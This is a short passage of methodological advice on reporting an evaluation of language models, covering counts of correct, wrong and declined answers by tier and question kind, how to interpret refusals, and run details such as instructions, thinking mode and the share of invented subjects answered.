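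### The figures to publish

The report should give the number of right, wrong and declined answers for every model, split by tier and by kind of question. Half-marks and failed requests should each have a separate column, so that readers don't have to work out refusals by subtraction. Counts are better than percentages because they show whether every model responded to the same number of questions.

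If a model declined half of T5, for example, the split by kind would show which kinds of question it declined. Declining every kind would suggest general caution, while declining only the computer scientist probes would suggest that the wording was responsible, because those probes invite the model to admit ignorance.

Readers also need the exact instructions, the thinking mode, the date of the run, the results of the hand check and the share of invented subjects that each model answered.
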